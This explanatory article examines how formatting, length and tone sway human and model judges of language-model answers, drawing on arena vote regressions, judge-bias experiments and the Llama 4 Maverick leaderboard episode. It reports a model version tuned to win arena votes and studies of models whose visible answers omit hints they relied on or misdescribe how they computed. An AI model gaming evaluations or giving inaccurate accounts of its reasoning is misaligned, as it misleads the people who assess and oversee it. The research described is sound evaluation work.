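# How writing style affects judgements of language models' reasoning

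## What a judge sees and what style can do to the verdict

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer in writing, and a judge usually has to assess their reasoning from that text. A judge is the person or model that scores or compares the answers. Each answer has both substance, which is what it claims and the reasons it gives, and style, which is its layout, length, wording and tone. Researchers study how much style affects verdicts that should depend on substance.

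Take a question about road safety. A town lowers the speed limit on its main road, and over the next year accidents there fall by a fifth. Did the lower limit cause the fall? A model might answer in conversational prose:

> I wouldn't credit the new limit yet. Accidents on the main road fell by a fifth, but they also fell by a fifth on the neighbouring roads, where the limit didn't change. Whatever made those roads safer could have made the main road safer too, so the drop alone doesn't show that the limit worked.

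The same argument also fits a list:

> **Conclusion:** The drop on its own doesn't show that the new limit worked.
>
> - **Main road:** Accidents fell by a fifth under the new limit.
> - **Neighbouring roads:** Accidents also fell by a fifth under the old limit.
> - **Explanation:** Whatever made the neighbouring roads safer could have made the main road safer too.

Both versions rest on the same two observations and the same rival explanation, so a reader has equal grounds for accepting either. The list is about a quarter shorter. Its bold labels and bullets come from markdown, a set of plain-text marks that display as headings, bold text and bullet points, and they make the two roads easier to compare. The prose has a speaker and joins its steps with "but" and "so", which a reader of the list has to supply. The list also drops the word "yet", which in the prose leaves room for later evidence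 in the limit's favour. Even a careful change of style can alter the substance a little, which matters for the experiments below.

Style also covers habits of phrasing. The philosopher Luciano Floridi's catalogue of how models write, which appears in Leiter Reports' *How LLMs write*, includes long preambles, hollow intensifiers, heavy bolding, frequent groups of three and a refusal to commit to any position. The last is a matter of reasoning as well as style, because an answer that never commits has no conclusion for its reasons to support.

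A common worry is that a likeable model seems cleverer than it is. In *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post, Thane Ruthenis (2025) wrote that "vibe checks" of how smart a model feels "are easily gameable" by giving it a better personality. Ruthenis guessed that this explained most of the affection for one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and pointed to an upgrade of OpenAI's GPT-4o after which people reported that it felt much smarter. OpenAI's research tool Deep Research also impressed Ruthenis at first because its summaries read as dense and intelligent, but the impression faded as Ruthenis used it more and found most of the content poor. Later models have overtaken the post's broader forecast of stalling progress, but the point about personality doesn't depend on that forecast. It is still one user's guess, and the upgraded models may also have become more capable.

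In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, most of them technical users, and found that 82% had informally tested models on their own prompts. When asked what they looked for, 92% chose correctness and 59% chose clarity. Most (86%) had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. A model's personality could cause this gap, but so could benchmarks that miss something useful. Respondents most often said that benchmarks miss how well a model fits their own work and style.

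### How people and models judge answers

In formal evaluation, a judge usually either scores one answer at a time or makes a pairwise comparison, picking the better of two answers to the same question. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) relied mainly on comparisons to study model judges (language models that score or compare other models' answers). They argued that a judge who scores without a reference answer struggles to be objective, because the surrounding context easily shifts the score. A comparison gives the judge another answer to measure against, but it also puts two styles side by side. When the answers are close in substance, style may be the only difference the judge can see.

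Human judges range from experts who mark against a rubric to members of the public who vote in an arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and choose between the replies. Arena votes measure preference and do not directly measure accuracy, as *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) points out about the French government's arena, Compar:IA. The arena's own description of its data, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some voters may not read both replies carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

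A model judge receives a prompt containing instructions, the question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), the verdict was "A", "B" or "tie", with reasons, and the set-up that agreed best with human verdicts cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. At that price, developers can run evaluations far too large for human readers. Developers also train reward models to predict which answers people prefer, then use the scores to train other models. If a reward model gives higher scores to a particular style, the models trained on those scores can learn to write that way.

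Some tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions and competition mathematics problems, have an answer key, so a program can often mark them without judging the prose. Even then, layout can interfere. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that their marking program missed correct mathematical answers surrounded by markup, which made the formatted answers look worse than they were. They switched to a model judge that compared each response with the known solution. An essay, a piece of advice or the speed-limit question has no key, so the judge has to assess the text itself.

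### True, sound and readable

You can use an answer key to check whether a conclusion is true, but not whether the reasons given for it are good. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and a valid argument is sound if its premises are true. Most everyday arguments only offer reasons that make a conclusion likely. Reasoning quality is a more general notion that covers all of these arguments, and it means how well the reasons support the conclusion.

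Ye and colleagues give two arguments that 3.8 is greater than 3.11. One is based on 0.8 being greater than 0.11, and the other on 3.8 having fewer digits. The conclusion is true, so a judge who checks only that will pass both arguments. But the rule about digits is false, since it would also make 3.8 greater than 4.11. Ye and colleagues call a judge's failure to penalise such an argument "fallacy oversight".

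An argument's readability doesn't show whether it is sound. The bad argument about digits is short and clear, and a correct proof can be nearly unreadable. Suppose the figure for the neighbouring roads in the speed-limit answer were wrong, and accidents there had not fallen at all. Both versions of the answer would lose their main reason but read just as well. A judge who could not check the figure could not detect the error from the text, however good the layout.

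Readability and reasoning quality are still partly related. Clear layout helps a reader find a missing step, and an argument is easier to fault when the reader can follow it. A judge may also reasonably value clarity for its own sake. The problem arises when a judge is asked which answer reasons better but chooses based on which was nicer to read.

### Working that the answer leaves out

The argument on the page also differs from the process that produced it. Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, and the reader often never sees it. OpenAI shows users only a summary of this working, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*.

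*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how often models' visible answers leave out hints that their traces mention. Young gave 12 openly available models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's support for a wrong option, and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted option. In 55.4% of them, the trace contained words related to the hint and the visible answer contained none. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Counting keywords misses paraphrases, and a trace of thousands of words has more chances to include a keyword than a short answer does. The rate also does not carry over to ordinary questions, because the sample includes only cases in which the model chose the hinted option. Even so, a judge who read only the answers in that 55.4% would have seen an argument for the chosen option and no mention of the hint.

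An explanation can also misdescribe how a model reached its answer when no hint is involved. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computation Claude uses to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is a valid argument that the sum is 95, but an incorrect account of how Claude computed it.

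Seeing the whole trace would narrow this gap but not close it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested which steps in a trace matter by restarting the model many times from each step and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice paused to look for a mistake, in similar words. The first pause had no effect on the chance of reaching that answer, but the second, which uncovered a sign error in a point's position, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Model judges asked to pick out the important steps from the text could beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the measurement noise allowed.

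A judge who evaluates an answer is therefore evaluating a written argument. The verdict may be enough for someone deciding whether to believe the conclusion, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will reason next time.

### Three links between style and verdict

Public votes between chatbots show associations between the style of an answer and how often it wins. For example, answers with lists might win more comparisons than answers in plain prose. Zilinskas and colleagues give two explanations that fit these associations equally well.

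One explanation is that style sways the judge. The list wins because it looks organised, and the same argument in prose would have lost. If so, the verdict contains an error, and evaluators should remove the influence of style from their scores.

The other is that style signals real quality. A more capable model may also organise its material more clearly, so that lists and good arguments appear together. A judge who favours lists will then often be right, and an evaluator who removes the influence of style will discard useful information.

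Lee and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that asking for a style changes the reasoning. A user who asks for a list may get a different argument from the one the model would have given in prose, with different steps and perhaps a different conclusion. They found that format requests alone lowered accuracy in most of the openly available models they tested, but had little or no such effect in most of the recent closed ones. Where accuracy falls this way, the judge may be reading the answer correctly. The answer itself has changed, so the remedy is to change the user's request.

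These links can operate together. A judge might learn from experience that organised answers tend to be better, which is true on average, and then wrongly favour the more organised of two answers whose arguments are identical.

### Experiments that separate them

To test whether style sways the judge, an experimenter holds the substance fixed and varies the style. Soumik built pairs of answers for which the correct verdict is a tie, so that any steady preference counts as bias. The measure is

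*b* = P(judge picks the target answer) − P(judge picks the other answer),

where the target is the answer that the suspected bias would favour. The value runs from −1 to 1. If a judge sees 50 such pairs and picks the target in 30, the other answer in 10 and a tie in 10, then *b* is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

Style bias is a preference for one presentation over another when the substance is the same. A judge shows it by calling the list about the speed limit better reasoned than the prose just because it is a list. Soumik tested for this bias with pairs in which one version used markdown and the other plain prose.

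Length bias is a preference for the longer answer when the extra length adds nothing. Ye and colleagues illustrate it with two wrong answers, "3.11 > 3.8" and a longer one that puts "As we all know, in mathematics" before the same claim. A judge with length bias picks the longer one. Longer answers are often more complete, and preferring them for that reason is not length bias. Soumik therefore included pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and each of the five model judges in the study chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

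Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. A judge who picks the first of two answers, and picks the first again after the experimenter swaps them, is choosing by position. Position bias can look like style bias if the answer formatted as a list always comes first, so Soumik added pairs in the opposite order.

Holding the substance fixed is hard, as the lost "yet" showed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models in *RATE*. They asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, and found that it also corrected spelling mistakes. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore counts the effect of better spelling as part of the attribute's effect. Their solution was to have the attribute changed back in a second rewrite and compare the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling. In a test where the true effect should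 have been close to zero, this method estimated an effect near zero, while simpler methods reported a spurious effect that grew with the number of typos.

When applied to real reward models, the method gave much smaller effects for length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that some reported length bias may be mainly an artefact. The correction assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. This is hard to satisfy for length, because a model may add new information when it expands an answer and delete some when it shortens one.

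To test whether style signals quality, an experimenter collects answers as models naturally write them and measures their quality in a way that style cannot affect, such as using an answer key or having experts mark the bare argument. If the well-organised answers are also the more correct ones, style carries information about quality. An experiment that holds substance fixed cannot show this, because it removes any correlation between style and quality.

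An experimenter can test whether a format instruction changes a model's reasoning by asking the same question with and without the instruction and checking both conclusions against a key. Writing tasks have no key, so Lee and colleagues had a model judge score each formatted response twice, once as written and once with the markup removed. If the markup itself had lowered the scores, removing it should have raised them again. For responses in LaTeX, a markup language for typeset documents, the scores barely changed, which suggests that the writing itself was worse.

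An experiment that records only the final verdict can miss style's effects on the argument and on the judge when those effects are opposite. If asking for bullet points weakens a model's argument but the judge favors bullet points, the two effects may cancel, and the scores will look as though style made no difference.

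## Bold text, lists and length in public votes between chatbots

Public arenas collect votes on a scale that laboratory experiments rarely reach. By 22 November 2026, the text ranking at Arena (2026), the best-known arena, covered 427 models and drew on 9.2 million votes. These votes show what people choose when they compare real answers to their own questions. But the two answers in each vote come from different models and differ in both substance and style, so analysts have to use statistics to separate the effects of style from those of substance.

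### How votes become ratings

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. It later became a company, which was called LMArena before it took its present name. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained in *Chatbot Arena* that the site reveals the two models' names only after the user votes.

To turn votes into ratings, the arena uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot a single number, its strength β, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths:

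P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A model that wins three votes in four has odds of 3. Under Bradley-Terry, the natural logarithm of A's odds against B is β_A − β_B.

Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Because it fits all the votes together, it can use shared opponents to compare two models that were never paired. It also accounts for the strength of each opponent, so a model that wins half its votes against strong rivals gets a higher rating than one that wins half against weak rivals.

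Arenas then convert strengths to a more familiar scale, borrowed from chess:

rating = 1000 + 400 × β / ln 10.

On this scale, a lead of 400 points predicts ten wins for every loss. A lead of 100 points predicts a win in about 64% of votes.

### Adding style to the regression

According to Arena's *FAQ*, one reason for using Bradley-Terry is that further terms are easy to add. Style control, a statistical adjustment of a ranking for measured features such as length and bold text, works in this way. The regression gets an extra term for each feature:

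log odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024, the features were length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. LMSYS measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and defined the difference as

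*z* = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing the difference by the total makes it proportional. A difference of 20 tokens becomes 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, the typical size of the difference across all votes, so that their weights could be compared.

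The regression can estimate a weight for length because the same models meet many times and their answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are longer than usual, the weight is positive, and the adjusted ratings exclude the advantage that length predicts. Suppose two models split their votes evenly, but A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than B's. With the weight of 0.249 that LMSYS estimated for length, A's adjusted rating is about 43 points below B's, because the regression attributes some of A's wins to its longer answers.

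The weight of 0.249 for length means about 28% higher odds of winning per standard deviation. The other features had much smaller weights: 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists then included some of the effect of length.

The adjustment moved several models a long way in the rankings. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th overall and from 2nd to a tie for 1st on harder prompts. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the method is still in use.

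LMSYS presented the adjusted ratings as a first step towards separating style from substance, and pointed out an obstacle that matters especially for reasoning. A model that works through a problem step by step writes a longer answer and may also reach a better one. The regression accounts for the answer's length but not its quality, so it deducts the effect of the extra length as style.

### Tone, emoji and Llama 4 Maverick

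In April 2025 the arena added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment. For LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their votes against neutral ones. The number of emoji had almost no weight in the regression once it included the other features.

Tone is hard to separate from correctness, as LMArena's examples of its tone categories show. In the "very negative" example, the model flatly rejects a nonsense question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, which is the right response. In the "negative" example, the model gets a riddle wrong, saying a girl has seven sisters when she has one. If cases like these are common, they may be one reason why very negative answers beat negative ones in 65% of votes.

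An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped under this adjustment. When Meta announced Llama 4 that month, its head of generative AI posted that an "experimental chat version" had an arena score of 1417, which put it in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the post, reported this ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

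LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described the answers in the published votes as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta said it had tuned the experimental model for conversation. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 11 April, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

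A gap of thirty places between two versions of one model shows how much a developer can gain by tuning for voters. The tuning may have changed the substance of the answers as well as their style, so the gap alone can't show how much of the gain came from style. LMArena's adjustment lowered the experimental version's rank, so some of its standing was associated with features the regression measured. The published votes record only preferences, so they can't establish on their own whether the livelier answers were less accurate.

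The episode also showed why developers might optimise for the ranking itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warned that relying heavily on one leaderboard could lead developers to fit their models to it without making real progress. Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires a developer who enters a model early to confirm in writing that it is identical to the planned public version. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Developers may still test several unreleased versions under code names and receive the results privately, and could use those results to choose the version whose style voters like best.

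### How the arena handles style now

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The style-controlled text ranking appears to be the default, since LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, labels it that way. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking would default to plain Bradley-Terry, without style control, from August 2025 while the company studied style's effects in search, which differed from those in ordinary chat. In ordinary chat, LMArena (2025) found the style weights fairly stable over votes from April to July of that year.

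The same technique can adjust for factors other than style. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from conversations that started with a single model and then turned into comparisons. Voters in these conversations favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

### Bold text, headers and lists in the French votes

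Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 French-language votes between 116 models on Compar:IA, the French government's arena, leaving out ties. For each vote, they reconstructed the text the user could see at the time, excluding later replies and separately stored reasoning traces. They then estimated the association between winning and each of five kinds of formatting, first in separate regressions and then in one regression with all five.

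| Feature | Change in win odds, feature alone | Change in win odds, all five together | Rating points, all five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | 30 |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | 15 |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | 11 |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | 6 |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | 1 |

Each percentage compares an answer with an opposing answer that has one standard deviation less of the feature. All the joint figures except the one for code blocks are statistically distinguishable from zero.

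The 19% figure for bold text is a rise in the odds of winning, not a 19-point rise in the chance of winning. When two models are evenly matched, each has odds of 1. If one answer has one standard deviation more bold text, its odds rise to 1.19, and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 1.19 / 2.19, or about 54%. On the rating scale, that is worth 400 × log₁₀(1.19), or about 30 points.

Four extra wins in a hundred can affect a model's rank, because ratings near the top of a leaderboard are close together. On the text ranking that Arena published on 22 November 2026, 29 points separated first place from eleventh.

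All the percentages in the table shrink when the regression includes the other features, and those for headers and lists shrink by about 60%. An answer with headers usually has bold text too, so a regression that includes only headers also picks up the association with bold text. Even the joint regression can't separate the features precisely, so their combined association is probably more dependable than the individual estimates. Multiplying the three joint estimates gives odds of 1.19 × 1.091 × 1.066, or about 1.38, for an answer one standard deviation ahead in bold text, headers and lists against an otherwise equal opponent, which is a 58% chance of winning. Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether features matter more in combination, such as bold text in an answer that already has headers, and found no reliable evidence that they do.

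The association between lists and votes is particularly unstable. When the most highly rated models on Compar:IA were paired, responses with more lists had 5.4% lower odds of winning. Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 LMArena votes and also found a slightly negative weight for bullet points in a regression that included word count and bold text.

### Length and vocabulary

Zilinskas and colleagues then added length and several measures of language to the regression, using the 127,092 votes with every measurement. In these votes, the increase in the odds of winning associated with bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0%, and lists no longer had a detectable association with winning. Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds.

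Varied vocabulary had the largest positive association in this regression, at 16.8%. The researchers measured variety as the share of different words in each stretch of 50 tokens, which keeps longer answers from scoring lower just because they repeat common words. They avoid calling it rich vocabulary, because an answer with more names and technical terms also scores higher. When they left out capitalised words as a rough check for names, the figure fell only to 13.3%. Readability measures added little.

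Length mattered much more when answers were short. In the shorter half of the votes, a standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% in the longer half. This fits the idea that extra length often adds something a short answer lacks, and that this benefit runs out as answers get longer. Voters who simply liked long answers would have less reason to stop caring about length when both answers were long. But the pattern could also arise if voters easily notice that one short answer is twice as long as another and miss the same difference between two long ones.

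Bold text appears to matter more in the French votes and length more in the LMSYS votes, but the figures aren't directly comparable. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their total, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference. The voters, languages and models also differed.

### Mathematics and other tasks

Formatting might have a weaker effect in mathematics, where a voter can sometimes check the answer. Zilinskas and colleagues found 1,472 votes on mathematics prompts. In these, bold text was associated with 16.3% higher odds, lists with 4.7% and headers with 1.5%, but the 95% interval for each figure included zero. The estimate for bold text is close to the overall 19%, and there were too few votes to tell whether formatting mattered less in mathematics.

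The larger categories give clearer results. Bold text was associated with 26.7% higher odds of winning in 44,870 votes on requests for explanations, and 38.9% higher odds in 2,618 votes on requests for advice. The estimate for bold text was negative only for translation (−11.8%), and its interval also included zero. The researchers sorted prompts into tasks by keywords and did not validate the method on these votes, so some prompts are probably in the wrong category.

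They also sorted the votes by subject. The estimate for bold text was positive in all 14 subjects with enough votes, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government. The smaller subjects had wide intervals, and the researchers caution against reading much into the order, so it is weak evidence that voters rely more on formatting where answers are harder to check.

### Longer conversations

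In 88.7% of the votes, the user had sent only one message before choosing. Bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of being chosen in these votes, but only 7.4% higher odds in longer conversations. These figures come from a regression that limited the influence of extreme differences, so they don't average out to the earlier 19%. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language to the regression, the figures for bold text fell to 15.8% and 3.1%. The association with varied vocabulary barely changed, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

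The researchers suggest that bold text and headers work as signposts. A voter who has seen only one reply from each model has little else to judge by, so an answer whose main points are easy to find may stand out. After several exchanges, the voter has also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. Research on teaching materials has found that such signposts help people learn, but it does not show that they matter less to readers who know more, so the researchers treat the idea as a hypothesis.

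Other explanations are possible. Users choose whether to continue the conversation, and those who do may have harder questions or care more about the answer. The measurement method may also matter, because the researchers combined each chatbot's replies before measuring the formatting. Ten extra bold phrases are less noticeable across four replies than in one, even if voters like bold text equally in both cases.

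### Which models moved

Adjusting for formatting barely changed the French ratings overall (the correlation between raw and adjusted ratings was 0.985). But many models have similar ratings, so some moved 20 or more places in the ranking.

| Model | Raw rank | Rank after formatting control |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2603 | 9 | 33 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80 | 102 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 3 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 |
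| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 15 |

Models that used a lot of formatting fell in the rankings, including Mistral's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and several models with more concise answers rose. The shifts were larger when Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for length and language. With those adjustments, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell by 48, and GPT-5.3, which rose by 43.

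Compar:IA's public website also adjusts for style by default, using a different set of votes. On 27 July 2026, switching the adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Someone who already believed that GPT-5.3 was the better model would find the adjusted ranking more convincing. But the researchers point out that this belief comes from other evaluations and prior expectations, so it can't independently confirm the adjustment. The adjusted ranking also still had oddities, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite staying well above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

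### Why the votes can't separate bias from quality

The regression could give bold text the same positive weight whether it sways voters or just tends to appear in better answers. Deducting that weight improves the ranking if voters choose answers because bold text looks good, but makes it worse if models use more bold text when they have more good points to make. The analyst can't tell from the votes which is happening.

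Including each model's strength in the regression removes part of this problem. Without it, Zilinskas and colleagues estimated that bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% in the full regression. Much of the larger estimate therefore arose because models that use more bold text also win more often. But adjusting for a model's overall strength doesn't account for differences in quality between its own answers. The same model may write a careful, well-organised answer to one question and a thin one to the next, and the regression treats any difference in formatting between them as purely a matter of style.

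The researchers also found that the more formatting a model used, the more its rating fell under the adjustment, with a correlation of −0.98. This confirms that the adjustment worked as designed, but it doesn't show that the lower ratings were justified.

Liu tried to get around the problem by looking only at close contests, between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. If style merely indicates which model is better, it should stop predicting the winner when the models are about equally good. Liu tested how well 11 features of the text could distinguish winning answers from losing ones. Across all votes, a ranking based on these features put a winning answer above a losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In close contests the figure fell to 58.5%, compared with 53% for a ranking based on the models' overall win rates.

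Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models is too strong, because style predicted the votes in these contests with only 58.5% accuracy, which is not much better than guessing. Even that small advantage could reflect the quality of the answers, since two models with the same overall win rate can still give one good answer and one poor answer to a particular question, and the better answer may also be better organised.

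Tests with answer keys offer another way to check the adjustment. Removing the influence of formatting should bring a ranking closer to the test results if formatting mainly misleads voters, and move it further from them if formatting mainly accompanies good answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they have no tendency to agree.

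| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw ranking | Formatting-controlled ranking | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) |
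| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) |

The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven benchmarks, but every interval includes zero, and the one for FrontierMath ends at zero. Because many of the same models appear in several rows, the seven drops are not seven independent signs of a pattern. The ranking that also adjusted for length and language agreed less with six benchmarks and more with one, and every interval again includes zero.

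These comparisons do not support the idea that formatting control makes the ranking a better measure of ability, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. The comparison with the Epoch index, the broadest of the seven, also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which moved so far on the public website. Benchmarks with answer keys measure correctness, but someone who asks an arena for advice may reasonably prefer the clearer of two correct answers.

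Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment. They also propose that arenas vary formatting at random while keeping the content the same, to find out whether formatting itself changes votes.

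## The same answer as bullet points and as prose

Soumik's pairs of markdown and prose answers have the same content, unlike the answers compared in arena votes, so the right verdict is a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model, wrote both versions of the answers to 50 questions. Between April and June 2025, five model judges each compared every pair twice, once with the markdown first and once with the prose first, for 100 comparisons per judge.

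Gemini 2.5 Pro had a score of 0.76 on Soumik's bias measure, which here is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Out of 100 verdicts, a judge would get that score by picking markdown 80 times, prose 4 times and a tie 16 times, or by picking markdown 88 times and prose 12 times with no ties.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
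| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

With 100 comparisons, chance can move a score near zero by about 0.2 in either direction, so GPT-4o may have had no preference. The other four markdown scores are too large to be due to chance.

The preference also depended on the subject. Each figure below comes from 20 comparisons.

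| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

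Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version of a mathematical answer every time. Soumik suggests that headers and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case the judges were partly responding to a real advantage. Even so, when two answers contain about equally good mathematical reasoning, layout will probably determine which one these judges choose.

### Length and position in the same test

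For the length scores in the first table, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed instructions to elaborate on answers without adding new facts, which raised their average length from 64 words to 178. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik's first analysis classified answers by where they appeared instead of by length, and the corrected figures are based on which answer was actually longer.

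In the corrected figures, three of the five judges preferred the longer answer. The paper still lists among its main claims that every judge preferred the shorter one, which seems to be left over from the first analysis. The negative scores for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o could be due to chance, since with only 50 pairs the margin of error is nearly 0.3 around zero. Llama's length bias is also slightly higher than its style bias, although the paper states that style bias was higher in every model.

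Position hardly mattered. When both answers were identical, no judge's preference for the first or second exceeded 0.04.

### Judges from 2026

Soumik's judges are now more than a year old, and newer ones do not all prefer the same format. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Each judge compared a correct answer in plain text with the same answer with a single bullet point in front of it, and had to choose which was more faithful to a source.

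| Judge | Chose the bullet, English answers of 1–2 words | Chose the bullet, Turkish answers of 16 or more words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 65% |

The two columns differ in both language and length, but length is the likelier cause of the different results, because very short Turkish answers gave results closer to those for the short English ones. DeepSeek favoured markdown in longer answers but disfavoured it in short ones, so testing only short answers would have wrongly suggested a general bias against markdown.

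Ballı's 0% result doesn't show that Google removed the preference that Soumik found in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A single bullet in front of one answer organises nothing, so a judge could reasonably find it pointless and still favour a well-structured list. Ballı also always showed the plain version first, so a judge that picked the first answer every time would get the same 0%. The test does show that one judge's markdown score can't be assumed to hold for another, even at a single length.

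Ballı quotes a higher range for Soumik's style scores, 0.76 to 0.92. That range appears to come from an earlier version of the paper, before Soumik added the comparisons that put the prose version first.

### Whether people share the preference

If people also find the markdown version better, a judge's preference for it may be correct. Soumik and two volunteers therefore looked at 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. One volunteer chose the first response all 30 times with the same confidence rating, and Soumik excluded those answers.

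The two remaining readers chose markdown in 63% and 50% of pairs, an average of 57%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik concludes that GPT-4o is in line with human readers and that the other four models are biased.

The human figure is much too uncertain to support that conclusion. Soumik gives a margin of 13 percentage points (44% to 70%), but that margin treats the 60 verdicts as independent. They came from two people judging the same 30 pairs, so the sample size for a claim about readers in general is two. The standard 95% interval for the average of two people who scored 50% and 63% is wider than the whole scale from 0% to 100%. Excluding the third person matters less, because including them would only lower the average to 53%.

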